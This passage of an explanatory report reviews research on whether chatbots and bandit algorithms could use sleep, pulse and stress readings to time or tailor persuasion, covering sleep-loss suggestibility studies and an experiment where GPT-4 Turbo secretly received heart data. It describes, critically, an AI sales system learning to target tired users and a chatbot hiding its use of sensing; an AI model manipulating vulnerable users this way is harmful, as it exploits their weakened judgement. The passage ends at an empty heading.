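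Some of the tests that do use sensors have involved office workers. In *Designing Opportune Stress Intervention Delivery Timing using Multi-modal Data*, Sano, Johns and Czerwinski (2017) recorded the computer use, sleep and heart rate of 30 office workers for ten days and trained models to predict the best moment for a short stress exercise. In *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, Howe, Bin Morshed and colleagues (2022) studied both the type of exercise and its timing with 86 participants over four weeks. Shimgekar and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that prompts triggered by sensors led people to complete more exercises than scheduled prompts did but didn't reduce stress significantly more, so a company that measured only completed exercises would have counted the sensors as a success.

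In a more recent experiment, reported in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance and a web page recorded mouse movements. When the software estimated that someone was overloaded, it offered help. If they accepted, they could select any part of the question, and a small language model explained it.

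The software made one estimate of mental load from the change in skin conductance and another from the mouse, for example from how often the cursor changed vertical direction and how long it hovered. Both also took account of whether the question was a hard one. The system used whichever estimate was higher and offered help if it exceeded a threshold, which started at 12 and moved after every question:

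| What happened | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| No offer, right answer | +1 |
| No offer, wrong answer | −4 |
| Accepted help, right answer | −1 |
| Accepted help, wrong answer | −2 |
| Declined help, right answer | +4 |
| Declined help, wrong answer | +2 |

A person with an estimated load of 10 would get no offer at first. A wrong answer would lower the threshold to 8, so the same load on the next question would trigger an offer. Someone who kept declining offers would soon stop getting them, even if their answers were wrong.

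Liu and colleagues compared this rule with one that moved the threshold in the opposite direction and one that moved it at random. Each participant tried all three. They report that, compared with the controls, the rule raised correct answers from 41 to 62 per cent and cut missed opportunities to help from 50.9 to 22.9 per cent.

These are large improvements, but they don't show how much the body signals contributed. All three versions used skin conductance and mouse movements in the same way, and differed only in how they moved the threshold. A better test would compare the full system with one that had no electrodes. The rule could change how often people were offered help as well as when, so some of the improvement may have come from more explanations. The software also knew the right answers, unlike an assistant helping someone decide about a job. A seller, however, gets a clear result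 to learn from each time, because the customer either buys or doesn't.

### The same software with a different target

None of these methods requires the message to benefit the person who receives it. A contextual bandit tries to increase whatever number its designers choose, which could be steps, minutes spent in an app or sales. Researchers have already used timing models to win attention. Mishra and colleagues describe a system that offered people entertaining content when their phone use suggested they were bored, and people were more likely to engage with it at those times. In another study, with over 680,000 users, people responded up to 49 per cent faster to notifications that arrived during breaks between activities.

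Changing the target can change which moments the software prefers. In this invented example, a company has run a micro-randomised trial for three possible targets, using the same users and the same sleep records:

| Target | Rested users | Tired users | When the software would send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps per walking suggestion | 60 | 20 | When rested |
| Extra minutes in the app per notification | 3 | 8 | When tired |
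| Sales per 100 offers | 10 | 16 | When tired |

If the software were set to increase steps, it would not message users when they were tired. Programmers would only need to change the column that defines success from steps to sales for it to target tired users instead. The figures are based on the assumption that tired people are easier to sell to, which may not be true.

The sales row also gives a way to work out what an unreliable detector is worth. If users are tired a quarter of the time, offers sent at random moments succeed this often:

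(0.25 × 16%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 11.5%

With perfect knowledge of who was tired, the seller would send offers only to tired users and succeed 16 per cent of the time. With a detector whose alerts are right half the time, half the offers would go to tired users and half to rested ones:

(0.5 × 16%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 13%

The poor detector captures 1.5 of the 4.5 points available, or a third. The stress detector described earlier, with 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity, would do slightly better. Because tiredness is fairly common in this example, about 57 per cent of its alerts would be right, and offers would succeed 13.4 per cent of the time.

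An assistant that told users they were exhausted and was wrong half the time would soon lose their trust. A seller who used the same detector to time offers would make 15 extra sales per 1,000 offers, and rested users who received an offer by mistake would see an ordinary advertisement. A detector that is too inaccurate for a health feature can therefore still be useful for selling, as long as its alerts are better than chance.

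Timing is useful only if the seller has to limit the number of offers. Over 100 days, a daily offer would produce an average of 11.5 sales per user, while offers on the 25 tired days alone would produce 4. If extra messages had no downside, the seller would sell the most by sending one every day. But if users would tolerate only 25 offers in that time, random timing would produce 2.9 sales, the poor detector about 3.3 and perfect timing 4. The decline in HeartSteps suggests that people do become less attentive to repeated messages, and daily offers would probably drive some users away.

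### Learning to target tired users without being told to

The sales system imagined earlier, which learns to time its offers for bad nights without any employee planning it, could be a contextual bandit. An engineer might give it every available fact about users, including last night's sleep, and set it to increase sales. At first the software would send offers more or less at random. If 1,000 users each received one offer on the same day, about 250 of them would be tired. At the example's rates, 40 of the tired users and 75 of the 750 rested ones would buy. Chance alone would produce a gap in success rates that large only about once in a hundred such days. The software would start favouring tired users, and the engineer might see only that sales had gone up.

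Learning the same thing from a single user, at one offer a day, would take nearly three years. Long records of one person also tend to have gaps. HeartSteps' year-long follow-up trial had 96 adults, and *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* modelled ten of them, chosen partly because less than 40 per cent of their key data was missing. A large company could avoid the wait by learning a pattern from all its users and applying it to a new one, much as Ally+ used a model trained on earlier participants.

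Removing sleep records from the software's input might not prevent this. If people who write at two in the morning are often tired, the software could learn to favour late-night messages instead. The company could check by comparing how often offers went out after short nights and after normal ones, but it would need the sleep records.

The studies of HeartSteps, Ally+ and the office workers don't show whether this has happened in practice, because their designers deliberately timed messages and chose health-related targets. The studies do show that the individual steps work, to varying degrees. An accidental case would need a system with a commercial target, access to signs of users' physical state and freedom to adjust its timing. Outsiders would have trouble recognising such a case without the company's logs.

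Some evidence suggests that body data alone doesn't make a language model adapt. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote replies with and without a person's body signals, and with and without an instruction to use them. Four researchers who didn't know which was which judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion. They saw adaptation in 99.6 per cent of judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, 2.8 per cent when it had only the signals, and 7.1 per cent when it had neither.

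The model in this test had no sales goal and got no feedback on which replies worked, so the result doesn't apply to a bandit algorithm that learns from sales. It does suggest that an assistant with access to a sleep record won't necessarily use it to influence people. Someone would have to instruct the assistant to do that, or it would have to learn from a target that rewards such influence.

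## Whether tired, stressed or aroused people are easier to influence

The invented sales figures above are based on the assumption that tired people are easier to sell to. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments that didn't involve chatbots. Psychologists have kept people awake, frightened them or given them tedious tasks, then measured how they responded to pressure, advice or temptation.

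These experiments variously measure suggestibility, compliance, impulsive choice and lasting attitude change. If someone wants the user to accept the job in another city, suggestibility would mean that the user comes to remember, wrongly, that the employer promised to pay for the move. Compliance would mean that they accept just to end the conversation, while privately doubting the decision. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* links suggestibility to people's beliefs and to confusion about where a memory came from, and compliance to a conscious effort to go along with a request in order to gain something, such as avoiding a quarrel. Taking the job for a bonus payable tomorrow, when a better offer is likely next month, would be an impulsive choice. Lasting attitude change would mean that the user still favoured the move a week later, after several good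 nights' sleep. Compliance is enough for a seller who needs the user to tap a button once, but a political campaign needs the new opinion to last until polling day.

### Signing a false statement after a night awake

In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues gave 88 students a series of computer tasks and repeatedly warned them not to press the Escape key because this could destroy study data. About a week after the first session, half the students slept eight hours in the laboratory and the other half stayed awake all night under supervision. In the morning, each student received a statement describing their visits, which falsely claimed that they had pressed Escape in the first session. The researchers asked the students to type their names below the statement to confirm that it was accurate, and asked again if they refused.

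| | Rested (44 students) | Awake all night (44 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 (18%) | 22 (50%) |
| Signed at the first or second request | 17 (39%) | 30 (68%) |

At the first request, the odds of signing were 22 to 22 in the sleepless group and 8 to 36 in the rested group:

odds ratio = (22 / 22) / (8 / 36) = 4.5

The sleepless students were 2.75 times as likely to sign, not 4.5 times, since 50 per cent of them signed compared with 18 per cent of the others. The odds ratio of 4.5 is also a rough estimate because there were so few students, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 11.8.

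Being too tired to read doesn't seem to explain why the sleepless students signed, since only one student in each group failed a comprehension check. Mood didn't explain it either. Sleep loss had a stronger effect on students who had given quick, wrong answers to logic puzzles in the first session. Students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 out of 7 also had much higher odds of signing than the rest, but that comparison pooled the two groups, so a high rating may mainly have identified people who had been up all night.

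The students didn't know what would happen if they signed, and those who typed their names may not have believed the statement. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, distinguish false confessions that people make only to comply from those they come to believe, and argue that sleep loss could contribute to both. A tired suspect may confess to escape a tiring situation, or because they are too confused to trust their own memory.

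If they signed mainly to end the session, the result depended on signing being the quickest way to end it. A tired user can dismiss a holiday offer by closing the app, which takes less effort than buying. Tiredness might therefore increase sales when buying takes one tap and refusing leads to more argument, but reduce them when buying requires a long form.

### Leading questions and altered memories

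The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale is a standard test of how people respond to misleading questions. As *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* explains, the examiner reads out a story and asks 20 questions about it. The examiner then tells the person they made mistakes, whether or not they did, and asks the questions again. According to *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, the "yield" score measures how readily people accept misleading information in the first round, and "shift" measures how much they change their answers after the criticism.

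Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe (1994), in *Interrogative suggestibility*, found that sleep-deprived people yielded to leading questions no more than others did, but changed significantly more of their answers after criticism. They may have given in to pressure more easily. The researchers instead attributed the changes to sleep loss making performance more variable. Someone whose answers fluctuate will change some of them when asked twice, even without criticism. Repeating the questions without criticism would help to separate these explanations.

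Longer sleep loss may have a broader effect. *Sleep and interrogation* (Krizan, Miller and Meissner, 2021) summarises earlier research in which people became more vulnerable to leading questions after about two days without sleep.

Other researchers use a misinformation test, in which people learn about an event, later receive false details about it, and then try to remember what happened. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, found that young adults who had spent a night awake were more likely than rested ones to include the false details in their accounts. The timing of the sleep loss seems to matter. *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details* reports more false memories when people were sleep-deprived as they learned about the event, but no significant effect when they lost sleep only afterwards.

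One possible reason is that a tired person forms a poorer memory of the event, leaving gaps that false details can fill. If the user read the job offer carefully on Monday while rested, a short night on Thursday might not make it much easier to mislead them about its terms. The short night would matter more if they first read the offer that evening.

People who haven't slept also make more memory errors when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one experiment in *Sleep Loss Produces False Memories*, the false-memory rate was 0.88 after a night awake and 0.77 after a night's sleep. In another, everyone stayed awake, and the rate was 0.83 with a placebo and 0.74 with caffeine. A sleep tracker would have recorded the same missed night for both groups in the second experiment, without showing which had received caffeine.

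These all test memory. They don't show that tired people are more likely to believe a false news story, because someone can misremember the details of a robbery and still be suspicious of a miracle cure.

### Why weak arguments may gain the most

The usual explanation for why tired people might be easier to persuade is that they examine arguments less closely. Psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed an influential version of this idea, the elaboration likelihood model, in the 1980s. According to the model, people evaluate an argument carefully only when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Otherwise, they rely more on cues that take little effort to use, such as how confident the speaker sounds or how many reasons the speaker gives.

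A simple formula shows what this implies. Let w be the weight that a person gives to the quality of the argument, with the rest going to cues:

agreement = w × quality of argument + (1 − w) × strength of cues

In this invented example, a weak argument scores 20 out of 100 and a strong one scores 80. An assistant presents both confidently, and its confidence is worth 60. For a rested user, w is 0.8, and for a tired one it is 0.4.

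| | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rested user | 28 | 76 |
| Tired user | 44 | 68 |

Tiredness adds 16 points to agreement with the weak argument and takes 8 points from agreement with the strong one. A seller with a good offer therefore does better presenting it when the customer is alert, and only a seller with a poor offer gains by waiting until the customer has slept badly. Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock found the same pattern with distraction in 1976. Students who had to track marks flashing on a screen agreed more with a message that had weak arguments, and less with one that had strong arguments, than students who listened undisturbed.

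The model also predicts that opinions based on cues fade sooner and are easier to reverse than those based on careful thought. A user persuaded late at night may have changed their mind by morning, but by then they may already have bought a non-refundable holiday.

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, tested something close to this with sleep loss. They asked 96 students to estimate flight distances between European cities. After each estimate, the students saw an adviser's figure and could revise their own. One adviser had supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 people at the task and the other 52nd. Some students had slept normally, while the others had been awake for 24 hours. The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

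weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a student guessed 1,000 kilometres, then settled on 1,100 after the adviser said 1,200, the weight would be 0.5.

On average, sleepless students moved 43 per cent of the way towards the advice, and rested students 34 per cent. When the adviser was mediocre, sleepless students moved 34 per cent and rested students 22 per cent. When the adviser was good, the figures were 53 and 47 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was clearest with the mediocre adviser, which is roughly what we would expect if sleepless students scrutinised advice less.

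But the experiment doesn't fit the model neatly. The students couldn't check the distances, so the adviser's rank was the main cue they had. If sleepless people simply relied more on cues, the gap between the two advisers should have widened. Instead it narrowed from 25 points to 19, so the sleepless students seem to have paid less attention to who gave the advice.

Häusser and colleagues had also expected sleepless people to take more advice because they would be less confident in their own judgement. That would have been fairly sensible, since the sleepless students' first estimates were off by an average of 52 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the rested students, although this difference narrowly missed significance. The sleepless students also gained more accuracy from the good adviser than the rested students did. It is reasonable for tired people to rely more on others who are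 honest, but an assistant that sells holidays might not be honest.

### Risk and impatience

There is only weak evidence that tired people are also easier to sell to because they care less about risk or want rewards sooner. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* found that sleep-deprived people were no more or less willing than usual to accept risk, unclear odds or possible losses. Krizan and Curran, however, cite betting studies in which sleep-deprived people became less sensitive to risk and lost more money. The first study did find that, when choosing between possible gains, sleep-deprived people relied less on information that would help them find the best option and more on information that would help them find one that was good enough. A seller might exploit this by showing a tired customer an acceptable but expensive package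 first, but the study didn't test sales tactics.

Researchers measure impatience by offering choices such as $50 today or $80 in a month. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review of such studies, found only three experiments on sleep loss in people. Two kept participants awake for 24 hours, and the third limited sleep to six hours a night for four nights. The largest had 34 participants, so these studies could easily have missed a small change in impatience.

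*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, another review, describes a study in which people who chose to sleep too little made riskier decisions than normal sleepers or people with insomnia. Their lack of sleep may not have been the cause, because people who regularly stay up too late may already be more willing to take risks. A watch could record five hours of sleep both for someone who stayed up playing games and for someone who tried to sleep and couldn't, but this study suggests the two might respond differently to a gamble.

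### From a night awake to an ordinary short night

The job-offer user slept for just under four hours and has been awake for nearly fifteen by nine in the evening. The sleep-deprived students in Frenda and colleagues' study had been up all night, and those in Häusser and colleagues' study had been awake for 24 hours. Few people who talk to a chatbot in the evening are that short of sleep, though some night-shift workers and parents of newborns are.

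Krizan and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the user's situation. They asked 143 people either to keep to their usual sleep schedule for two nights or to go to bed two hours later and get up two hours earlier. Wrist-worn motion sensors recorded an average of 4.6 hours of sleep a night in the short-sleep group and 6.9 hours in the other. The participants then ticked which of 20 offences, such as shoplifting or drink-driving, they had committed, and an interviewer asked them to describe the most serious.

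The short-sleep group admitted to similar offences but gave 7 per cent less information. On average they supplied 4.67 of the six kinds of detail the researchers counted (who, what, where, when, why and how), compared with 5.00 in the other group. The difference was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The participants faced no legal risk, and the researchers analysed usable interviews with only 118 of them.

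In this experiment, tired people gave an interviewer less information. They also tended to report less motivation to remember, though that difference wasn't significant. Giving details takes effort, whereas the students in Frenda and colleagues' study only had to type their names to do what the researchers asked. An assistant designed to get users to talk at length about their finances might therefore be more successful when they have slept well.

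Studies of several short nights in a row give stronger evidence that ordinary sleep loss can make people easier to mislead. After seven nights with five hours in bed, the young adults in Lo and colleagues' study, and a separate group of 54 adolescents, remembered more false details than well-rested people did. The review of decision-making also describes a study in which people cheated more after a week of five to six hours a night. A wearable can fairly easily record a week of bad sleep, which may be more useful to a manipulator than a single bad night.

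Krizan and Curran conclude that researchers don't yet know how tired people must be before they become more likely to admit to things they haven't done. They note that people differ greatly in how well they cope with lost sleep, but can cope fairly well with mild fatigue if they have some freedom in how they do a task. Chatbot users usually have that freedom, since they can reread a message, ask for a shorter version or answer the next day.

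The effect of the time of day may also differ from person to person. In an experiment that Krizan and colleagues cite, evening types admitted to more wrongdoing in the morning and morning types to more at night. But Häusser and colleagues found no link between being a morning or evening type and taking advice.

### Stress and arousal

A stressed person may be easier or harder to influence, depending partly on what they feel. Häusser and colleagues cite experiments in which anxiety made people take more advice, apparently by lowering their self-esteem, while anger made them take less. Both emotions are unpleasant and can raise the pulse, so a system that waited for a fast pulse and an unhappy tone could catch some users when they were unusually open to advice and others when they were unusually resistant. Gratitude also made people take more advice, so a seller might do better to wait until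 the user had just thanked the assistant.

Arousal can also affect persuasion without a strong emotion. In a 1988 study, David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes used exercise to raise people's arousal before showing them an advertisement. Highly aroused people were influenced more by whether a celebrity endorsed the product, and less by the quality of the arguments, than moderately aroused people were. This fits the theory of reduced scrutiny.

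Experiments on compliance suggest that people may be easier to influence just after a stressful moment ends than at its peak. In 1998, Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Richard Nawrat reported that jaywalkers were more likely to agree to a request if they had heard what sounded like a police whistle and then seen that no officer was there. In a laboratory version, people who had just learned they would not receive electric shocks complied more often than people who were still expecting them. A chatbot that detected only a raised pulse would have trouble telling these groups apart, because the heart keeps beating fast for a while after the danger has passed.

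Stress also affects people's decisions when no one is trying to persuade them. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined the results of many experiments and found that stressed people, on average, took slightly more risks and chose rewards slightly more readily, often to their disadvantage. These experiments mostly used brief, intense stress, such as giving a speech to unfriendly judges, so the findings may not apply well to someone who has worried about money for months.

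### Mental fatigue and the ego-depletion dispute

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the idea of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If they were right, a chatbot could weaken users' resistance by asking them to make a few difficult choices before trying to persuade them. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* still treats self-regulation as depending on a finite resource when it explains why suspects confess.

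Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their analysis of published experiments found an average effect of d = 0.62, meaning that the tired group's average score was 0.62 standard deviations worse than the untired group's. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen tired person would do worse than a randomly chosen untired person 67 per cent of the time. But small studies with striking results are more likely to be published than small studies that find nothing, and when another team corrected for this, the effect fell close to zero.

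In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants tried to reproduce the ego-depletion effect and failed. Supporters of the theory blamed the task used to tire participants. In the original version, people first got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to break the habit by following more complicated rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that the replication had left out the habit-forming step. *Discover* reported that Baumeister had recommended the task himself, although he said he had never been especially keen on it.

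Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, answered that objection by asking specialists in ego depletion to propose the tasks. At 20 of the 36 laboratories, participants crossed out letters and then tried to solve impossible puzzles, and the researchers measured how long they persisted. At the others, participants wrote a story, some under difficult rules, and then answered questions that required careful estimation. The study recruited 3,531 people and found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. With an effect that size, a person from the tired group does worse than a person from the other group only about 52 per cent of the time. The result is more convincing because Kathleen Vohs, who led the project, had long defended the theory.

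The researchers had excluded 30 per cent of participants under rules they set in advance. When they included everyone, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny (d = 0.08). It was larger among people who reported more fatigue. That may mean depletion occurs only when a task tires people, or that people who struggled with the first task both felt more tired and did worse on the second. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that even this study hadn't settled whether ego depletion exists.

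Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, therefore used a much harder task. Across 14 samples, 2,078 participants had to resist looking towards a distracting signal for 30 to 40 minutes, then took a test of whether they could hold back a response. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, accepts that the study produced a robust effect but argues that the researchers had simply made people tired. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) calls the effect's replicability well established, while *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) found no evidence that the effect grew as people kept working.

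Given these replications, there is little reason to think that a few awkward questions from a chatbot would weaken a user's resistance to persuasion. Half an hour or more of hard mental work may have some effect, but the replications measured performance on tests of self-control, and people who do worse on those tests may not be easier to persuade.

Inzlicht gives examples of fatigue from ordinary work. Doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of a long day, and medical staff clean their hands less often at the end of a 12-hour shift. In both cases the tired person may be choosing what takes less effort, since writing a prescription is often easier than explaining to a patient why they don't need one. An assistant could guess at this kind of fatigue from a calendar with nine hours of meetings, even if the user had slept well.

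## Experiments in which an agent adapted its persuasion to body signals

Even if tired or stressed people are sometimes easier to influence, a chatbot with readings from their bodies could persuade them better only if it did something useful with the readings. The most direct test so far is the main experiment in *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), in which Wei and colleagues had a chatbot argue against people's opinions while a headset measured their pulse and pupils.

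### Four arguments in a headset

The researchers recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university. Each used a scale of 1 to 7 to rate 20 statements on subjects such as AI ethics, education and social media, then picked four topics they had a clear view on. They put on a virtual-reality headset and talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which took the opposite side in replies of at most two sentences. Each conversation lasted six to eight minutes. Afterwards, they rated the topic again and rated how persuasive the chatbot had been, from 1 to 7.

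The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations, but the chatbot received the headset's measurements in only two. In those two, it also received instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the measurements. Participants didn't know about any of this during the first two conversations, one with the measurements and one without. Before the third, the researchers told them that the chatbot would have access to their pulse and pupil measurements from then on. It received them in only one of the last two conversations, so in the other, participants thought it was using their measurements when it wasn't.

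The readings themselves were crude. For each turn, the model received the standard deviation of the pulse between the moment its message appeared and the moment the participant submitted a reply. It received the same figure for each pupil, plus averages recorded at rest. If the headset recorded pulses of 72, 74, 79 and 75 beats a minute, the average would be 75 and the standard deviation would be:

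√((3² + 1² + 4² + 0²) / 4) ≈ 2.5 beats a minute

The same four readings give 2.5 in any order, so the figure shows how much the pulse varied but not whether it rose or fell. A flashing red light also reminded participants that they had 50 seconds to answer, which could have affected their pulse and pupils regardless of what they thought of the argument.

### More persuasive, by two measures

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on average when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. The difference of 1.42 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17) barely changed when the researchers adjusted for which conversation came first. Even the higher rating was just below the middle of the scale, so participants didn't find either version especially persuasive. After they learned about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points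 and was no longer statistically significant.

The second measure was whether people changed their minds. The researchers left out three conversations in which the participant started at the neutral midpoint, because the chatbot had no opposite side to take.

| Change in the participant's rating | With readings (47 conversations) | Without readings (46 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the chatbot's position | 25 (53%) | 12 (26%) |
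| None | 16 (34%) | 28 (61%) |
| Away from the chatbot's position | 6 (13%) | 6 (13%) |

The share of conversations in which participants moved towards the chatbot's position doubled with the readings, and the odds of moving were about 3.2 times as high. On average, participants ended up 0.57 points closer to the chatbot's position with the readings than without them. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be close to zero.

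These attitude figures combine the conversations before and after the announcement. The researchers found no evidence that the effect on attitudes differed between the two halves, but 24 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about secret sensing than the persuasiveness ratings. Participants also gave their new ratings straight after each conversation, so nobody knows whether the changes in opinion lasted.

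### Did the readings make the difference?

The chatbot with the signals also had extra instructions, so the experiment can't show which of the two made it more persuasive. In the preliminary test described earlier, judges saw adaptation in 99.6 per cent of judgements when the model had both signals and instructions, 15.1 per cent when it had only the instructions, and 2.8 per cent when it had only the signals.

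GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have needed both an instruction and some figures before its replies looked adapted. The replies might have looked just as adapted if the figures had been random, because a language model told to infer a mood from numbers will usually come up with one. The researchers don't claim that the model recognised emotions accurately, and they didn't test whether it did.

The instructions may have worked mainly by changing the chatbot's style. When the chatbot received the readings, an average of 67.9 per cent of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 91.9 per cent when it did not. The conversations were also 0.77 turns shorter on average, although individual replies were about the same length. A chatbot that states its case may sound more convincing than one that keeps responding with questions. If so, a company could get the same result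 without a headset by telling its chatbot to ask fewer questions.

Other research suggests that facts about a user can change a model's manner in this way. In *Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT played a robot encouraging a reluctant patient to go to physiotherapy. The patient's lines were the same in every version. When the researchers told the model that the patient was 85 and had worked as an administrative assistant, 27 observers found the robot more persuasive, apparently because it seemed more assertive and expressive. They rated a written conversation with a fictional patient, so the study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. But it shows how personal information can make a model more persuasive even when the model makes little use of what the information means.

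The Wei study has other weaknesses. Each conversation was about a different topic, so a few weakly held opinions could by chance have ended up in the conversations with readings. The researchers partly addressed this by adjusting for each opinion's initial strength, and the effect on attitudes barely changed, at 0.54 points. They also used only one model.

### Giving the chatbot someone else's pulse

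A better experiment would keep the instructions the same and change only the readings. It would need four versions of the chatbot:

| Version | Instructions to infer a state and adapt | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | None |
| Instructions only | Yes | None |
| Borrowed readings | Yes | Another person's |
| Real readings | Yes | The participant's own |

Wei and colleagues compared the plain version of the chatbot with the one that had real readings. Comparing real readings with readings borrowed from someone else would show whether the chatbot gained anything from information about that particular participant.

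The version with instructions only is necessary because borrowed readings might make the chatbot less persuasive than it would be with no readings. In two studies of appeals for donations, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that messages personalised for the wrong kind of recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. A wrong pulse would be harder to notice than a wrong age, but a chatbot that kept soothing someone who was already calm could still annoy them. In that case, real readings would beat borrowed ones even if they were no better than no readings.

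Such an experiment would need many more participants. The results of the Wei study imply that the difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference between two versions that everyone tries, the usual approximation is:

number of people ≈ (2.8 × 1.8 / difference)²

The experiment would need about 50 people if the readings themselves accounted for half of the 1.42 points, and about 200 if they accounted for a quarter.

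Wei and colleagues studied how a chatbot adapts its wording. The holiday seller in the earlier example instead used a sleep record to choose an evening for its sales pitch. A test of that would have to keep the pitch the same and change only the day. Liu and colleagues did something similar in their experiment on offering help, where they changed only the timing rule.

### Telling people about the sensing

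Many safeguards assume that people can resist an influence if they know about it, and psychological theory gives this some support. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) describes the Persuasion Knowledge Model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to the model, people respond to persuasion using what they know about the topic, the persuader and persuasion tactics. A customer who realises that a compliment is part of a sales technique may stop enjoying it and start to distrust the seller. Advance warning can also lead people to prepare counterarguments.

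The ratings in the Wei study partly fit this theory. After adjustment for whether the chatbot had readings, average persuasiveness in the four successive conversations was 2.84, 3.24, 1.96 and 2.12. The ratings dropped suddenly when participants learned about the sensing, whereas boredom would more likely have caused a gradual decline. But every participant learned about it halfway through, so anything else that changed then could also explain the drop. The ratings after the announcement were also close to 1, the lowest possible score, which left less room for a gap between the chatbot with readings and the one without.

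The announcement had no detectable effect on how far participants moved towards the chatbot's position. Those who heard it may have thought less of the chatbot but been influenced just as much. One participant who knew about the sensing said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Someone in that position doesn't know which sentences to be suspicious of, despite the warning.

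Research on other kinds of disclosure shows a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which learning that AI had produced content changed how people judged it more than what they chose or shared. Labels on synthetic social-media posts affected what people believed about AI's involvement but had little effect on whether they engaged with them. The effect on opinion can also be positive, as in a study where disclosure slightly increased how trustworthy people found news rewritten by a language model.

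Advertising in chatbots is closer to the holiday example. In an experiment described in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people often failed to notice personalised ads in a chatbot's replies. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive. A company that depends on users' trust would therefore have a reason to avoid such advertising or leave it undisclosed.

To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to randomly assign which participants are told about the sensing before the first conversation. They could also compare a general notice, such as "This assistant can use your heart rate," with a specific one, such as "I'm being more direct because your pulse varied a lot." Only the specific notice tells users what the assistant is doing with the data, so that they can object to it. Wei and colleagues recommend showing users when sensed data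 affect a reply, but their experiment didn't test whether that would help people resist persuasion.

### Looking for signs of persuasion in the body

Long before current chatbots, *Communication and Persuasion Technology* (2006) proposed that future systems could sense people's emotions from heart rate variability and variation in vocal pitch, then choose a persuasion strategy to suit. Its two experiments tested the measurements but not the persuasion.

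In a review of this field, Spelt, Westerink and colleagues (2022) distinguish systems that adapt to a person's physiological state from those that adapt to physiological reactivity, meaning how the body responds to something. A sleep record describes only a state, whereas the readings in the Wei study were closer to a measure of reactivity because they covered the time from each message to the reply.

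A system that adapts to people's reactions would ideally have a bodily sign that a message is working or that the person is resisting it. The same research group had looked for a sign of resistance in *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019). Reactance is the mixture of anger and threatened freedom that people can feel when told what to do. The researchers showed one of two videos to people who ate meat more than five times a week, and analysed data from 56 of them. One video told viewers to become vegetarian, and the other stressed that the choice was theirs.

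The commanding video made people angrier and more likely to feel that their freedom was under threat, as the researchers had intended. Viewers' hearts beat an average of 1.3 beats a minute faster during the persuasive messages than at rest, and their HRV fell. But these changes were no larger with the commanding video than with the gentler one. A system with only the heart and skin readings couldn't have identified which group was angrier.

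The body measurements were more useful when combined with people's intention to eat less meat, which they had stated a week earlier. Intention alone explained 11.2 per cent of the variation in reactance, and adding heart measurements raised this to 20.1 per cent. However, a faster pulse, which usually indicates arousal, and higher HRV, which usually indicates relaxation, were both associated with less reactance. The researchers called this contradictory and said it needed replication. They also didn't test the formula on new people, so some of the improvement may have been specific to these 56 participants.

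Neither video changed viewers' attitudes or intentions, so the experiment couldn't show how the body responds when persuasion succeeds. Spelt, Asta and colleagues (2022) later measured heart and skin signals in 70 people during another video about eating less meat, and this one did affect viewers' moral beliefs. Neither experiment adapted its videos to viewers' body signals, so the results could help someone design an adaptive system but don't show that one would work.

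### Systems that respond to what they measure

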